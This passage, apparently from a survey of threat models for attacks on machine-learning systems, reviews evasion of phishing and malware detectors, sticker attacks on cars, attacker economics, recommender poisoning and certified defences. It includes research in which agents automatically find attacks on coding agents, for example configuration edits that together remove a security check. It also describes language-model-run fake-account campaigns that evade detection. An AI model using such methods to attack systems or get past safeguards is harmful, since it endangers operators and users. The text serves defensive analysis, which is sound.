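where $\mathcal{T}$ contains every sequence of available transformations. No $\varepsilon$ appears in it. The price is precision, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define "works" as passing a fixed set of tests, and plausibility usually takes a human judge.

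The constraints expose weaknesses in earlier attacks. One attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists what the app may use. The app kept working, but a simple check for unused permissions would remove the additions. Changing real code to give a program one feature the attacker wants also brings in other features, some of which may make the program look more suspicious.

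Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that satisfies all four constraints by transplanting working code into malicious apps. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded a well-known malware detector and a version of it hardened against evasion. Altering an app took a few minutes on average.

### Rewriting a phishing page in about 30 queries

*Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) argues that a phishing page is harder to alter than an image, which only has to look the same, or malware, which only has to function, because the page has to do both. Their attack still got every test page past Google's phishing page filter, in less than a second per page. Up to 81.25% of the altered pages also got past a commercial detector that the attack had not queried. The attacker could query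 Google's filter without limit and see its score, which was plausible because the filter ran on the user's own computer.

*Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) attacks phishing detectors that compute features from a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. These are features such as the share of links that lead to other sites, or whether the login form sends its data elsewhere. The attack uses 16 ways to rewrite the code without changing what the visitor sees or what the page does, 14 of them new and two from earlier work. It needed very few queries to the detector.

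One of these rewrites replaces the outside address in a login form with a harmless one and adds a script that restores the outside address when the page loads. Another hides part of the page using a method other than the two common ones that a feature checks for. Others add invisible links until the proportions of links look normal.

The attacker sees the detector's score but doesn't know its weights, thresholds or exact features. The attacker first tries eleven rewrites that only need to be applied once, keeping each one that lowers the score. Five rounds follow. Each round tries the other five rewrites, which add links and similar elements, and keeps the best result if it lowers the score. This takes $11 + 5 \times 5 = 36$ queries per page.

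Montaruli and colleagues tested six detectors on 100 phishing pages, with each detector set to raise a false alarm on 1% of legitimate pages. Without an attack, the detectors caught between 72% and 97% of the phishing pages. Earlier attacks that only added hidden links left detection rates between 33% and 96%. The researchers' new attack brought all six to 0% within about 30 queries, including three that also used features of the page's address, which the attack didn't change.

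The attack must leave the page looking exactly as before, a stricter requirement than a phisher faces. But it also relies on seeing the detector's score, and a browser shows only whether there is a warning. Montaruli and colleagues left attacks that use only the warning, and tests on detectors in commercial use, to future work. They also designed the rewrites around features from published detectors.

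A detector that ran a page's scripts before computing its features would undo some of the rewrites, including the one that disguises the login form. One that also examined a picture of the page would still have the page's appearance as evidence, since the rewrites don't change it.

Montaruli and colleagues suggest certified robustness as one defence. An ordinary $\ell_2$ certificate would give little protection here, because many of the features take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Changing any one of them moves the input by at least 1, so a certificate with a radius of 0.64 would not cover even a single change.

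### When the input is text

The closest counterpart to a norm ball for text uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Cullen and colleagues mention edit-distance certificates for sequence classifiers. But edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. Deleting the word "not" and a space from "Do not pay this invoice" changes only four characters but reverses the instruction, while rewording the whole sentence may preserve its meaning.

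A limit on edits makes sense if attackers actually make small edits. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley because its designers built it to withstand a change that spammers were making at the time, which was to misspell the words that gave them away.

For language models, there is often no reason to require that an altered input resemble an original. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog doesn't fool an image classifier, so researchers had to require that the altered picture still show the cat. But a chatbot should never give out dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything. This suits the problem, but it removes the bounded set of inputs that certificates for image classifiers depend on. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences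 for language models on a similar basis.

What counts as an attack also becomes less clear. If someone supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the attacker has gained nothing. Defining the harm precisely helps with this part of the problem. For the email agent, a tester can check whether a file went to an outside address without judging any wording.

Instead of a distance, a threat model for text can specify where the attacker's text appears, how long it may be, what it has to achieve and who else will read it. For the email agent, the rule might let a stranger send one message of up to 10,000 characters in any wording, but not alter the user's request or files. The mail server can enforce the length limit. Requiring the message to look harmless as well is justified only if the user reads it before the agent acts on it.

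## What the attacker wants and what the attack costs

To earn anything from a phishing page that gets past the detector, the phisher still needs someone to open it, believe it and type in a password, and then has to use the password before the bank blocks the account. A threat model that defines the attacker's goal as "make the classifier wrong" leaves out these steps, so an operator can't use it to judge how dangerous an attack is.

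### From a wrong output to a harm

The chance of harm is a product with one factor for each step. For the phishing page,

$$\Pr[\text{theft}] = \Pr[\text{passes}] \times \Pr[\text{visitor types password} \mid \text{passes}] \times \Pr[\text{password works} \mid \text{both}].$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of altered pages get past the classifier, 10% of the people who reach them type in a password, and half of those passwords still work when the phisher tries them. Then only 4% of attempts end in a theft, although the attack success rate against the classifier is 80%. The second and third rates have to be measured on pages that got past the classifier, because the changes that got them past it may also make visitors suspicious.

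The system around a model can also help the attacker. If one wrong output sets off a lasting reaction, an attack that often fails against the model may nearly always succeed against the system. Cars that read traffic signs illustrate both effects.

### Traffic signs that a car remembers

Many new cars use a camera to recognise road signs and show them on the dashboard. Several research groups have designed stickers that stop a model from recognising a sign, but tested them mostly on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three of these attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. They had no access to the cars' recognition models, so they designed the stickers using two substitute models.

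Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limits, with one car doing both. The researchers tested six sticker designs against each of these five functions, running each of the 30 combinations three times. They drove at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

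Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs. Both defeated stop-sign recognition in the same car, but no sticker defeated that car's speed-limit recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one model to another. Those earlier figures didn't predict which attacks would work on a car. The two that worked had transferred only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time, while the third had transferred 89.8% of the time and failed on all four cars.

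Some of the 28 failures may conceal an attack that sometimes works, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Even so, the results show that success on one car is weak evidence of success on others. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) had reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled the production system of a real car in drive-by tests.

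Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory and cleared it only after passing its location. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

If a car has such a memory, an attack that hides a sign fails as soon as the car recognises the sign once on its approach. An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there has to work only once. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it sees, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $j$. If the stretches are independent, the success rates for the whole approach are

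$$\text{hiding: } \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{appearing: } 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If an attack succeeds independently 50% of the time in each of five stretches, it hides an object in all five about 3% of the time and makes one appear in at least one about 97% of the time. A researcher who averages over camera frames would report 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, for an attacker who has the model's weights:

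| Attack | Average success per frame | Calculated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The paper behind SIB also contains an appearing attack. It looked less effective than the hiding attack when measured frame by frame, but its calculated success rate against a car with memory is 87.6%. If the attacker has to develop both attacks on substitute models, the success rates are 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. A threat model therefore has to specify whether the attacker wants to hide a sign or make one appear.

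Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the only car without it also resisted every sticker, and the car that two of the stickers fooled has it. A missing symbol on the dashboard doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, since a driver who watches the road can still see the sign. Missing a sign would matter more in a car that stops for signs by itself.

### Whether altered phishing pages still fool people

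A phisher has to fool the detector and the visitor with the same page. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) studied whether phishing pages fool visitors. They asked 470 people in the United States to judge screenshots of 15 web pages each. All participants saw some legitimate pages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. The researchers had altered some of these evasive pages to get past their own detector. The rest were made by real phishers and had evaded a commercial detector.

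| Phishing page | How often participants recognised it |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Small images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56%, depending on the change |
| Added typos | 85% |
| Made by real phishers | 63% |

A new background changes far more pixels than a typo does, yet only three of the 89 comments the researchers analysed for those pages mentioned the background. A limit on the number of altered pixels would therefore rule out the new background, which visitors overlook, and allow the typo, which they notice.

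Adding typos can still help a phisher. The researchers' own detector caught 98% of unaltered phishing pages, so out of 1,000 people sent to such pages, about 20 would reach one and about ten would believe it. If a page with typos always passes the detector, about 150 of 1,000 visitors would believe it. With a new background instead, about 500 would. A phisher should prefer the new background, but one who knows only how to add typos would still fool about 15 times as many people as one who changes nothing.

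These numbers are rough. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they probably recognised more of it than they would at home. Someone who believes a page may still not type a password into it. The real phishers' pages may have been easier to recognise because their makers were careless, and the study had no unaltered versions to compare them with.

People act as a last line of defence in companies. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analysed phishing messages collected at five companies over ten months. The messages had passed every security layer before recipients recognised and reported them. The collection leaves out any message that nobody reported, so it can't show how often people fail.

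### Three cases from practice

The real phishing pages in the user study came from Apruzzese and colleagues, who were looking for evidence that criminals use attack methods from academic papers. They found no such incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which in July 2022 alone could not classify some 9,000 phishing pages with confidence. Experts had to check these pages by hand, and most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a sample of 100 pages and found decades-old tricks.

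PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, an unofficial copy of a record from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, appears to describe the same sample. It lists eleven tactics, and Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), which announces a talk by two of the researchers, also mentions eleven. The most common tactics were altering the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). According to the record, the pages evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the system still identified them as phishing.

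This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the sample contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary. The detector would confidently accept pages from a phisher who used gradients well, so the experts would never see them. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

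Their second case is Facebook's layered defence against spam. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Every layer combines learned models with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system considers several layers before it reacts, and it delays its reaction. A spammer has to get past every layer and learns little about which one stopped him. An attack that needs an immediate answer to each query would have trouble even if it could easily fool any single model.

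The third case is a contest in evading phishing detectors, and CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) is the organiser's account of it. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code of each so that seven increasingly difficult models accepted it, without changing how it looked in a browser. They scored a point each time a model accepted a page, up to one point per model for each page, and the organiser broke ties by the number of queries. Four of the nine participants reached the maximum of 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The participant in last place made 110,222 queries and scored three points.

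The winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, encoded each page as a block of characters and mixed in passages from the Bible to make the letter frequencies more natural. A script then rebuilt the page in the browser. The third-placed contestant went through a list of popular websites until he found one that all seven models accepted, Adobe's homepage, and hid the phishing pages inside a copy of it. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on their expertise.

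Query counts are a poor measure of the effort these attacks take. The third-placed contestant submitted a solution first, and the winning team submitted last. The winners had seen that the leader needed only 343 queries, so they designed their attack to use very few. They needed 288 fewer queries than the third-placed contestant, but they may well have spent more hours on the task, which did not count towards the ranking.

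Researchers have mostly ignored the cost of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses, and none counted human work.

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to describe an attacker who targets the whole system and to include the cost of both attack and defence, including human work. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Using such defences is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the operator doesn't claim that they also stop someone who knows how they work.

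### When an attack pays

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability $p$, that success is worth $V$ to the attacker and that the attack costs $C$. On average, it pays if

$$pV > C.$$

The cost includes working hours, accounts, computing and the expected penalty for getting caught.

Facebook's *spam fighting scale recap* (2015) describes a defence that changes both sides of this inequality. Spammers abandon campaigns that lose money, so the company raised $C$ by making developer accounts scarce and requiring extra verification. It also lowered $V$ by detecting campaigns sooner.

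A security claim in the cost form is useful for the same reason. If every successful attack costs at least 1,000 dollars, an attacker who expects to gain 200 dollars has no reason to try. The operator still has to estimate $V$, and can easily use the wrong figure. A thief might sell a stolen account for five dollars and leave its owner with thousands of dollars in losses. Here $V$ is five dollars, because the thief decides whether to attack based on that gain, but the operator should decide how much to spend on prevention based on the owner's losses. For attackers who want revenge or military secrets, $V$ is whatever they are willing to spend, which may be far more than any market price.

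### Repeated attempts

As in the example of the 200 planted emails, an attack with a small success rate becomes more likely to succeed at least once as the attacker repeats it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, or about 63% for $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$.

More attempts also cost more. Suppose that each attempt costs $c$, that the attacker stops after the first success or after $k$ failures, and that preparing the attack costs a fixed amount $F$. The expected number of attempts is $(1-(1-p)^k)/p$, so the expected profit is

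$$\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)\left(V-\frac{c}{p}\right)-F.$$

Further attempts increase only the first factor. If $V$ is below $c/p$, the attack loses money at any number of attempts. If $V$ is above it, more attempts help recover the cost of preparation. For example, suppose an attempt costs one dollar and has a 1% chance of success, and success is worth 500 dollars. An attacker who makes up to 100 attempts, stopping at the first success, earns about 254 dollars on average after paying for the attempts. That doesn't cover a preparation cost of 1,000 dollars, but if the same preparation works against four similar targets, the attacker makes a small profit on average.

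The figure of 63% depends on independence, which can fail in either direction. Repeating one attack often gives the same result each time, because the model has the same weaknesses on every attempt. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, every sticker worked in all three runs on a given function or in none. CUJO AI likewise expected that a trick would beat a detector on every page or on no page, which is why it built seven models for its contest. If 1% of tricks always work and the rest never do, an attacker who tries one trick 100 times has a 1% chance of success, far below 63%. In general, if tricks have different success rates $\theta$ with an average of $p$, repeating a randomly chosen trick gives

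$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^k\right] \le 1-(1-p)^k,$$

because $(1-\theta)^k$ is a convex function of $\theta$.

The formula for cars with a memory has the same problem. A sticker that hides the sign along the whole approach on half of all drives, and nowhere on the other half, succeeds 50% of the time, but the formula would give 3% for five stretches.

A shared weakness is worse for an operator with many users. If 100 users each have an independent 1% chance of falling victim to a campaign, the average is one victim, and a campaign with ten is extremely unlikely. If the campaign works on either everybody or nobody, the average is still one victim, but one campaign in a hundred hits all 100 users.

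Attempts also stop being independent when attackers learn from their failures, and the formula then gives too low a figure. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted fell from 87% to 66% between 150 and 320 queries. With the same independent chance of success on every query, the share would have fallen only to about 74%.

Operators can learn too. If they block anyone who fails ten times, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has less than a 10% chance of getting through. A tester who wants to know what 100 attempts can achieve should therefore let an attacker who learns make 100 attempts against the operator's usual countermeasures.

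### Applications that may not need a robust model

Some researchers and practitioners think most applications don't need a robust model, because so much can stand between a wrong output and a harm. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* takes this view. An engineering manager at Facebook similarly advised in 2015 that changes to a product are often better than spam classifiers.

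Robust training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, while a limit on new accounts doesn't affect accuracy and also works against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A bank that can reverse a payment doesn't need a perfect fraud detector. Some models also have few potential attackers, since about a quarter of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues gave third parties no access.

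But other design choices are enough only if they stop every serious wrong output before it causes harm. The browser's warning may be the last automatic check before a person has to judge the page, and people recognised only about half of the unaltered phishing pages even when they were looking for them. If the email agent sends a contract to a stranger, nobody can undo it. Using several layers of defence also helps less if one trick gets past all of them, which is more likely when the layers are models trained on similar data.

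There is also little evidence for the word "most". Facebook can afford many layers of defense, and the security company's detector had other components to catch what one model missed, but a small shop may have a single classifier and nobody watching it. No source here gives the number of applications that have adequate safeguards outside the model. An operator can settle the question for one system by assuming that the model is wrong whenever the attacker wants it to be, and working out the resulting harm. If that harm is acceptable, the model doesn't need to be robust. If not, the operator needs either better safeguards or evidence about how hard the model is to fool.

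### When agents search for attacks

The phishing contest rewarded expertise, which is expensive, but agents can now do some of the experts' work. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for weaknesses in Claude Code and Codex, two programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. The attacking agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the targets ran on MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

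Before each attempt, an attacking agent writes down why the attack should work and what result would refute that explanation. It then runs the attack, checks what the target did and updates the explanation. If at least three tests confirm an explanation, the agent saves it for later use. One saved explanation is that several edits to a configuration file may each be harmless but together remove a security check.

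The search took between 28 and 100 attempts in each of 18 settings, one for every combination of program, target model and benchmark. Mao and colleagues then gave the attackers new tasks with one attempt each and no feedback. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier automated method tested.

The results are less impressive when compared with the attacks that the benchmarks' developers had published. The table gives averages over the three target models, first for Claude Code and then for Codex.

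| Benchmark | What the attacker writes | Attacks found by agents | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | the user's messages | 77%, 75% | 65%, 55% |
| AgentDyn | content that the agent reads | 25%, 20% | 11%, 5% |
| DTap | either | 48%, 37% | 49%, 37% |

The published attacks, which required no search, succeeded 37% of the time on average. The search therefore added about ten percentage points overall and nothing on DTap. Its largest relative gains were on AgentDyn, where it more than doubled the success rate for Claude Code and nearly quadrupled it for Codex. AgentDyn is the benchmark closest to the case of a stranger sending the email agent a message. However, the published attacks were written for these benchmarks, and an attacker who faces a new product has no such collection to copy from.

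Query counts understate the cost here too, because they leave out the attacking agents' computing. Each attack could run for ten minutes and use up to 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. A hundred attacks run one after another take less than 17 hours, plus planning time, and don't need an expert present.

In the profit formula, cheaper search mainly lowers the preparation cost $F$. Suppose an attack earns two dollars per target after running costs. If preparing it takes 10,000 dollars' worth of expert work, the attacker needs 5,000 targets to break even. If an agent can prepare it for 100 dollars, 50 targets are enough. Small products and single companies with unusual systems, which were not worth an expert's time, may then become worth attacking, so their operators can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack.

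Other obstacles don't shrink in the same way. An attacker still needs accounts, has to turn stolen data into money and may go to prison. Making accounts hard to get and detecting attacks quickly therefore keep much of their value as defenses. A limit of a few hundred queries protects less than it did, since a search can succeed with fewer than 100. The attacker also needs a capable model, as the tests on Gemini 4 Argon showed.

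Operators can run the same search. Mao and colleagues wrote patches based on the conditions named in their explanations, and these lowered the success rate on AgentHazard by 41 percentage points. Attackers can search the patched agents for new weaknesses, so operators would have to repeat their own search, at least after every change to the model or its tools.

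## How attackers act as users of a recommender system

A seller who wants a shop to recommend his kettle can try to influence the recommender through fake customer accounts, without breaking into the shop's servers. This is possible because customers' activity on the site becomes training data. On social networks, this data can also include which accounts users block or report.

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the choices of others. If many customers who bought a certain toaster also bought a certain kettle, the system recommends the kettle to other buyers of the toaster. The system keeps these choices in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. An entry might be a rating from 1 to 5, or 0 if the user has never rated the item. An attacker who opens an account adds a row to the matrix and chooses its entries.

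Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, treated this as an optimisation problem, and Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, applied it to neural networks. The attacker adds $m$ fake users to $M$ genuine ones. Each fake user rates the target item $t$ and at most $n$ other items, known as filler items. The recommender trains on the enlarged matrix and shows each genuine user $u$ a list $L_u$ of $N$ items. The attacker chooses the fake ratings to maximise the hit ratio,

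$$\mathrm{HR}_t = \frac{|\{u : t \in L_u\}|}{M},$$

which is the share of genuine users whose list contains the target. The limit $m$ stands for the cost of accounts. The limit $n$ helps the fake users avoid detection, because most genuine users rate few items. Finding the best ratings exactly is impractical, so attackers look for good ones on a substitute model.

### What the attacker knows about other users

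An attacker who knows what genuine users like can choose better filler items. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the whole matrix, because sites such as Amazon and Yelp display their users' ratings and anyone can write a program to collect them. This assumption is reasonable for ratings but not for clicks, which a shop has no reason to publish. The kettle seller could collect the ratings but would have to guess the rest, using best-seller lists and the recommendations themselves as clues.

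In one test, an attacker who knew only some of the users' ratings did almost as well as one who knew them all. The test used MovieLens-1M, a research dataset with about a million film ratings from 6,040 users, and added 5% fake users. A randomly chosen film reached 0.99% of genuine users when the attacker knew all the ratings and 0.92% when the attacker knew only 30% of them.

"Black-box" is an unreliable label here too. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin et al., 2023) uses it for an attacker who doesn't know the model but still has the interaction data. The paper mainly studies an attacker with full access to the model, to find the greatest possible damage.

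Two newer attacks assume less. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, give the attacker only part of the data, from the same platform or a similar one, and point out that parts of Amazon's and Steam's data are public. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, describe an attacker who knows nothing about the model and gets feedback only from the recommendations shown to the fake accounts. ("Shilling" is an older name for attacks with fake users.) But this attacker still knows a good deal about the users, because the procedure takes the clean matrix as an input and looks up which other items the target's existing users have rated.

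In a federated recommender, each user's device trains on that user's own history and sends only model updates to a server, so an attacker may have no access to other users' data. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who sees the shared model, as every device does, but nobody else's history. The attack worked on research datasets when 0.1% of users were malicious. These users have to send made-up updates, which takes more than clicking and rating.

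### Sixty accounts or ten thousand

Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a share of all users. Wang and colleagues call 1% a common setting, with fake users who rate no more items than the average genuine user. The number of accounts this requires depends on the platform:

| Fake users as a share of genuine ones | Accounts needed among 6,040 users | Accounts needed among a million users |
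|---|---|---|
| 5% | 302 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 60 | 10,000 |
| 0.05% | 3 | 500 |

One person could plausibly manage 60 accounts, but 10,000 would take an organisation or a supplier, so a result at 1% on MovieLens is weak evidence about a large platform.

IndirectAD is an attempt to lower that share. Items that customers have little interest in are hard to promote, so the attacker first picks a "trigger" item that is easier to promote to them. The fake users then choose both items, and the recommender learns to associate the two. The toaster would be the trigger for the kettle. To find a trigger, the attacker trains a substitute model on the available data and checks which item responds best to one round of optimisation. Further optimisation then fills in the rest of the fake profiles.

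Mao and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets and three kinds of recommender. They built the fake profiles from half of the users' data, then trained the recommender under attack on all the users' data. On a dataset of Amazon book ratings with 21,965 users, they added ten fake accounts, which they report as 0.1% of users because they count only the half that the attacker sees. With one recommender, this raised the share of targeted users' 20-item lists that included the target book from zero to 1.14%. Five fake accounts raised it to 0.38%, while an earlier attack left it at zero with either five or ten accounts.

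These percentages correspond to very few people. All the results for this dataset in the main comparison are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests a target group of 1,050 users. If so, ten fake accounts got the book onto 12 people's lists. At that rate, each fake account gets a product onto about one targeted customer's list, and most customers who see a product don't buy it. The attack could still be profitable if the product is expensive or if the same accounts can promote many products.

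The gains on MovieLens-1M are less certain. Three fake accounts raised the hit ratio from 5.36% to 6.51%, and a single account raised it from 5.82% to 6.20%, but the two starting values, both measured without an attack, differ by nearly half a percentage point.

These experiments also don't show whether an attacker on a larger platform would need the same share of accounts or the same number. Poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents. For a recommender, the number of accounts might depend on how many genuine customers buy the target and the trigger. If so, an attacker could promote a rarely bought product on a huge platform with few accounts. Mao and colleagues did not attack a live platform, and they warn against treating their results as evidence about one.

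### A campaign run by agents

Nguyen and colleagues use language models to run the fake accounts as a group. In each round, a coordinating model gives every account one of four roles. Some accounts explore by rating popular or related items, others build up a normal-looking history, a few promote the target, and the rest do nothing. If the target stops rising or the platform seems to be ignoring the accounts' ratings, the coordinator slows down or replaces the accounts that look most suspicious.

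The attack beat every earlier attack in the comparison on six datasets. On a small MovieLens dataset, an unpopular film appeared in 0.18% of users' ten-item lists without an attack, 1.36% with the best earlier attack and 4.0% with the new one. For an Amazon dataset and the same kind of recommender, the figures were 0.04%, 0.58% and 1.61%. The number of fake users ranged from 0.5% to 3% of the user base, so an attack on a platform with a million users would require thousands of accounts.

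Attackers don't need the best language model to act as users of a recommender system. In one comparison, the hit ratio was 4.15% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.24% with Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

The researchers ran this attack only on recommenders they had trained themselves, so it did not touch a live platform either. A campaign took about 24 minutes of computing. A real campaign would also have to wait for the platform to learn from each of the 18 rounds, which would take more than four months if the platform retrained its recommender once a week.

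The attacker would also get less feedback. The coordinator tracks the target's average rank, but if a shop shows only ten products, the attacker can't tell whether the kettle has risen from 5,000th place to 500th. They would see no progress until the kettle appeared among the ten products shown to a fake account.

### What accounts cost and who notices them

The cost of an attacker's account depends on which user actions the recommender learns from. Clicks are nearly free once the account exists. Purchases cost money, although sellers who buy their own product get most of it back. Filler purchases from other sellers cost the full price unless the buyer can return them. Platforms can limit how many accounts one device or internet address may open. None of the attack papers gives a price per account. If an account cost one dollar to open and maintain, accounts equal to 1% of a million users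 would cost 10,000 dollars, and 0.05% would cost 500 dollars.

Platforms can make attacks harder by detecting fake users and removing their accounts or ignoring their data. Detectors look for unusual rating patterns, but they miss many fake users. Fang and colleagues found that a detector trained on examples of real and fake users missed 20% to 50% of the fake ones. Huang and colleagues tried a detector on their own attack, and it missed about 30% of the fake users.

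False alarms are a bigger problem when fake users are rare. Suppose a platform has a million genuine users and 500 fake ones. If its detector catches 70% of the fake users and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, the detector would flag 350 fake users and 10,000 genuine ones. The platform can't reasonably ban them all, but it can quietly give their data less weight in training. The genuine users would lose little, and the attacker wouldn't learn which accounts had stopped working.

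The newer attacks seem to evade detectors almost completely, but some of the detection results are worse than guessing. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake user a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing yields 0.5. One established detector scored at most 0.22 against IndirectAD, which means it consistently rated fake users as less suspicious than genuine ones. A defender who reversed its scores would get an AUC of at least 0.78.

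The agent-run attack shows the same pattern. Five detectors were 33% to 40% accurate against it, but at least 75% accurate against the earlier attacks. Reversing their verdicts would make them 60% to 67% accurate, so the low scores don't show that the accounts look like genuine users, though attackers could adapt to a reversed detector.

Mao and colleagues also built a simple detector that looks for unusual pairs of items. It reached an AUC of 0.72 when every fake user chose both the trigger and the target. When only 30% of them did, the attack was harder to detect (the AUC fell to 0.61), but its hit ratio also fell by nearly half, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

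### A certificate against fake users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defends against fake users without having to recognise them. It draws many random samples of $s$ users each, trains a separate recommender on each sample and combines their votes to decide what to show each user. As in randomised smoothing, the certificate comes from a vote over random variations. If there are few fake users, most samples contain none, so the attacker can't influence most of the votes.

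The certificate guarantees that at least $r$ of the $N$ items originally recommended to a user stay on the user's list after the attack, however the $m$ fake users rate and even if the attacker knows everything about the system. The system computes $r$ separately for each user, and $r$ shrinks as $m$ grows.

A simplified version of the argument shows how quickly this happens. Only samples that include a given user can vote on that user's list. In the default setting, each of them votes for one item. The share of these samples without fake users is

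$$q = \binom{M-1}{s-1}\Big/\binom{M+m-1}{s-1} \approx \left(1-\frac{s}{M}\right)^m.$$

At best, the clean votes are spread evenly over the $r$ protected items, giving each a share of $q/r$. To leave fewer than $r$ of these items on the list, the attacker has to get $N-r+1$ other items onto it, and can give each of them at most $(1-q)/(N-r+1)$ of the votes. The guarantee is therefore possible only if

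$$\frac{q}{r} > \frac{1-q}{N-r+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{r}{N+1}.$$

For MovieLens-1M, the researchers drew 100,000 samples of 500 users and recommended ten films. With these settings, the certificate can at most protect all ten films against one fake user, five films against nine fake users, or one film against 27. The actual guarantees are weaker because the recommenders don't agree perfectly. With 60 fake users, about 1% of all users and a common attack size, only about 0.6% of the relevant samples would be free of fake users, and the certificate would guarantee nothing.

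Using fewer than about 240 users per sample would make it possible to guarantee one film against 60 fake users, but each recommender would have less to learn from. Larger platforms also need many more samples, because among a million users, 100,000 samples of 500 would give each user only about 50 votes.

When there is no attack, voting can slightly reduce accuracy or improve it, depending on the type of recommender. In a test with samples of 1,000 users, 26.3% of the films recommended by voting were ones that the user had rated in the held-out data, compared with 27.0% for a single recommender of the same type. With another type of recommender, voting raised the figure from 32.4% to 36.3%. But larger samples weaken the certificate, and with 1,000 users per sample it can't protect even one film against more than 13 fake users.

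The certificate also offers little protection against the kettle seller. He needs only one place on each list, and a guarantee that nine of ten products will stay leaves one open. Jia and colleagues claim protection only against attacks that aim to make recommendations worse overall, and leave attacks that promote a product to future work.

The guarantee does not cover hijacked accounts. The proof assumes that the attacker adds rows and leaves the rows of genuine users unchanged, but someone who steals a customer's password, or pays existing customers to rate a product, changes those rows. Whatever the attacker knows, the certificate covers ten new accounts but not ten stolen ones. If only a few accounts were hijacked, a random sample would probably miss them too, so a similar certificate may be possible, but it would need its own proof.

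A shop also can't compute the certificate from data that already contain fake users, because the calculation starts from a clean matrix. The shop must independently estimate how many accounts an attacker could open.

### When blocking and reporting are the attack

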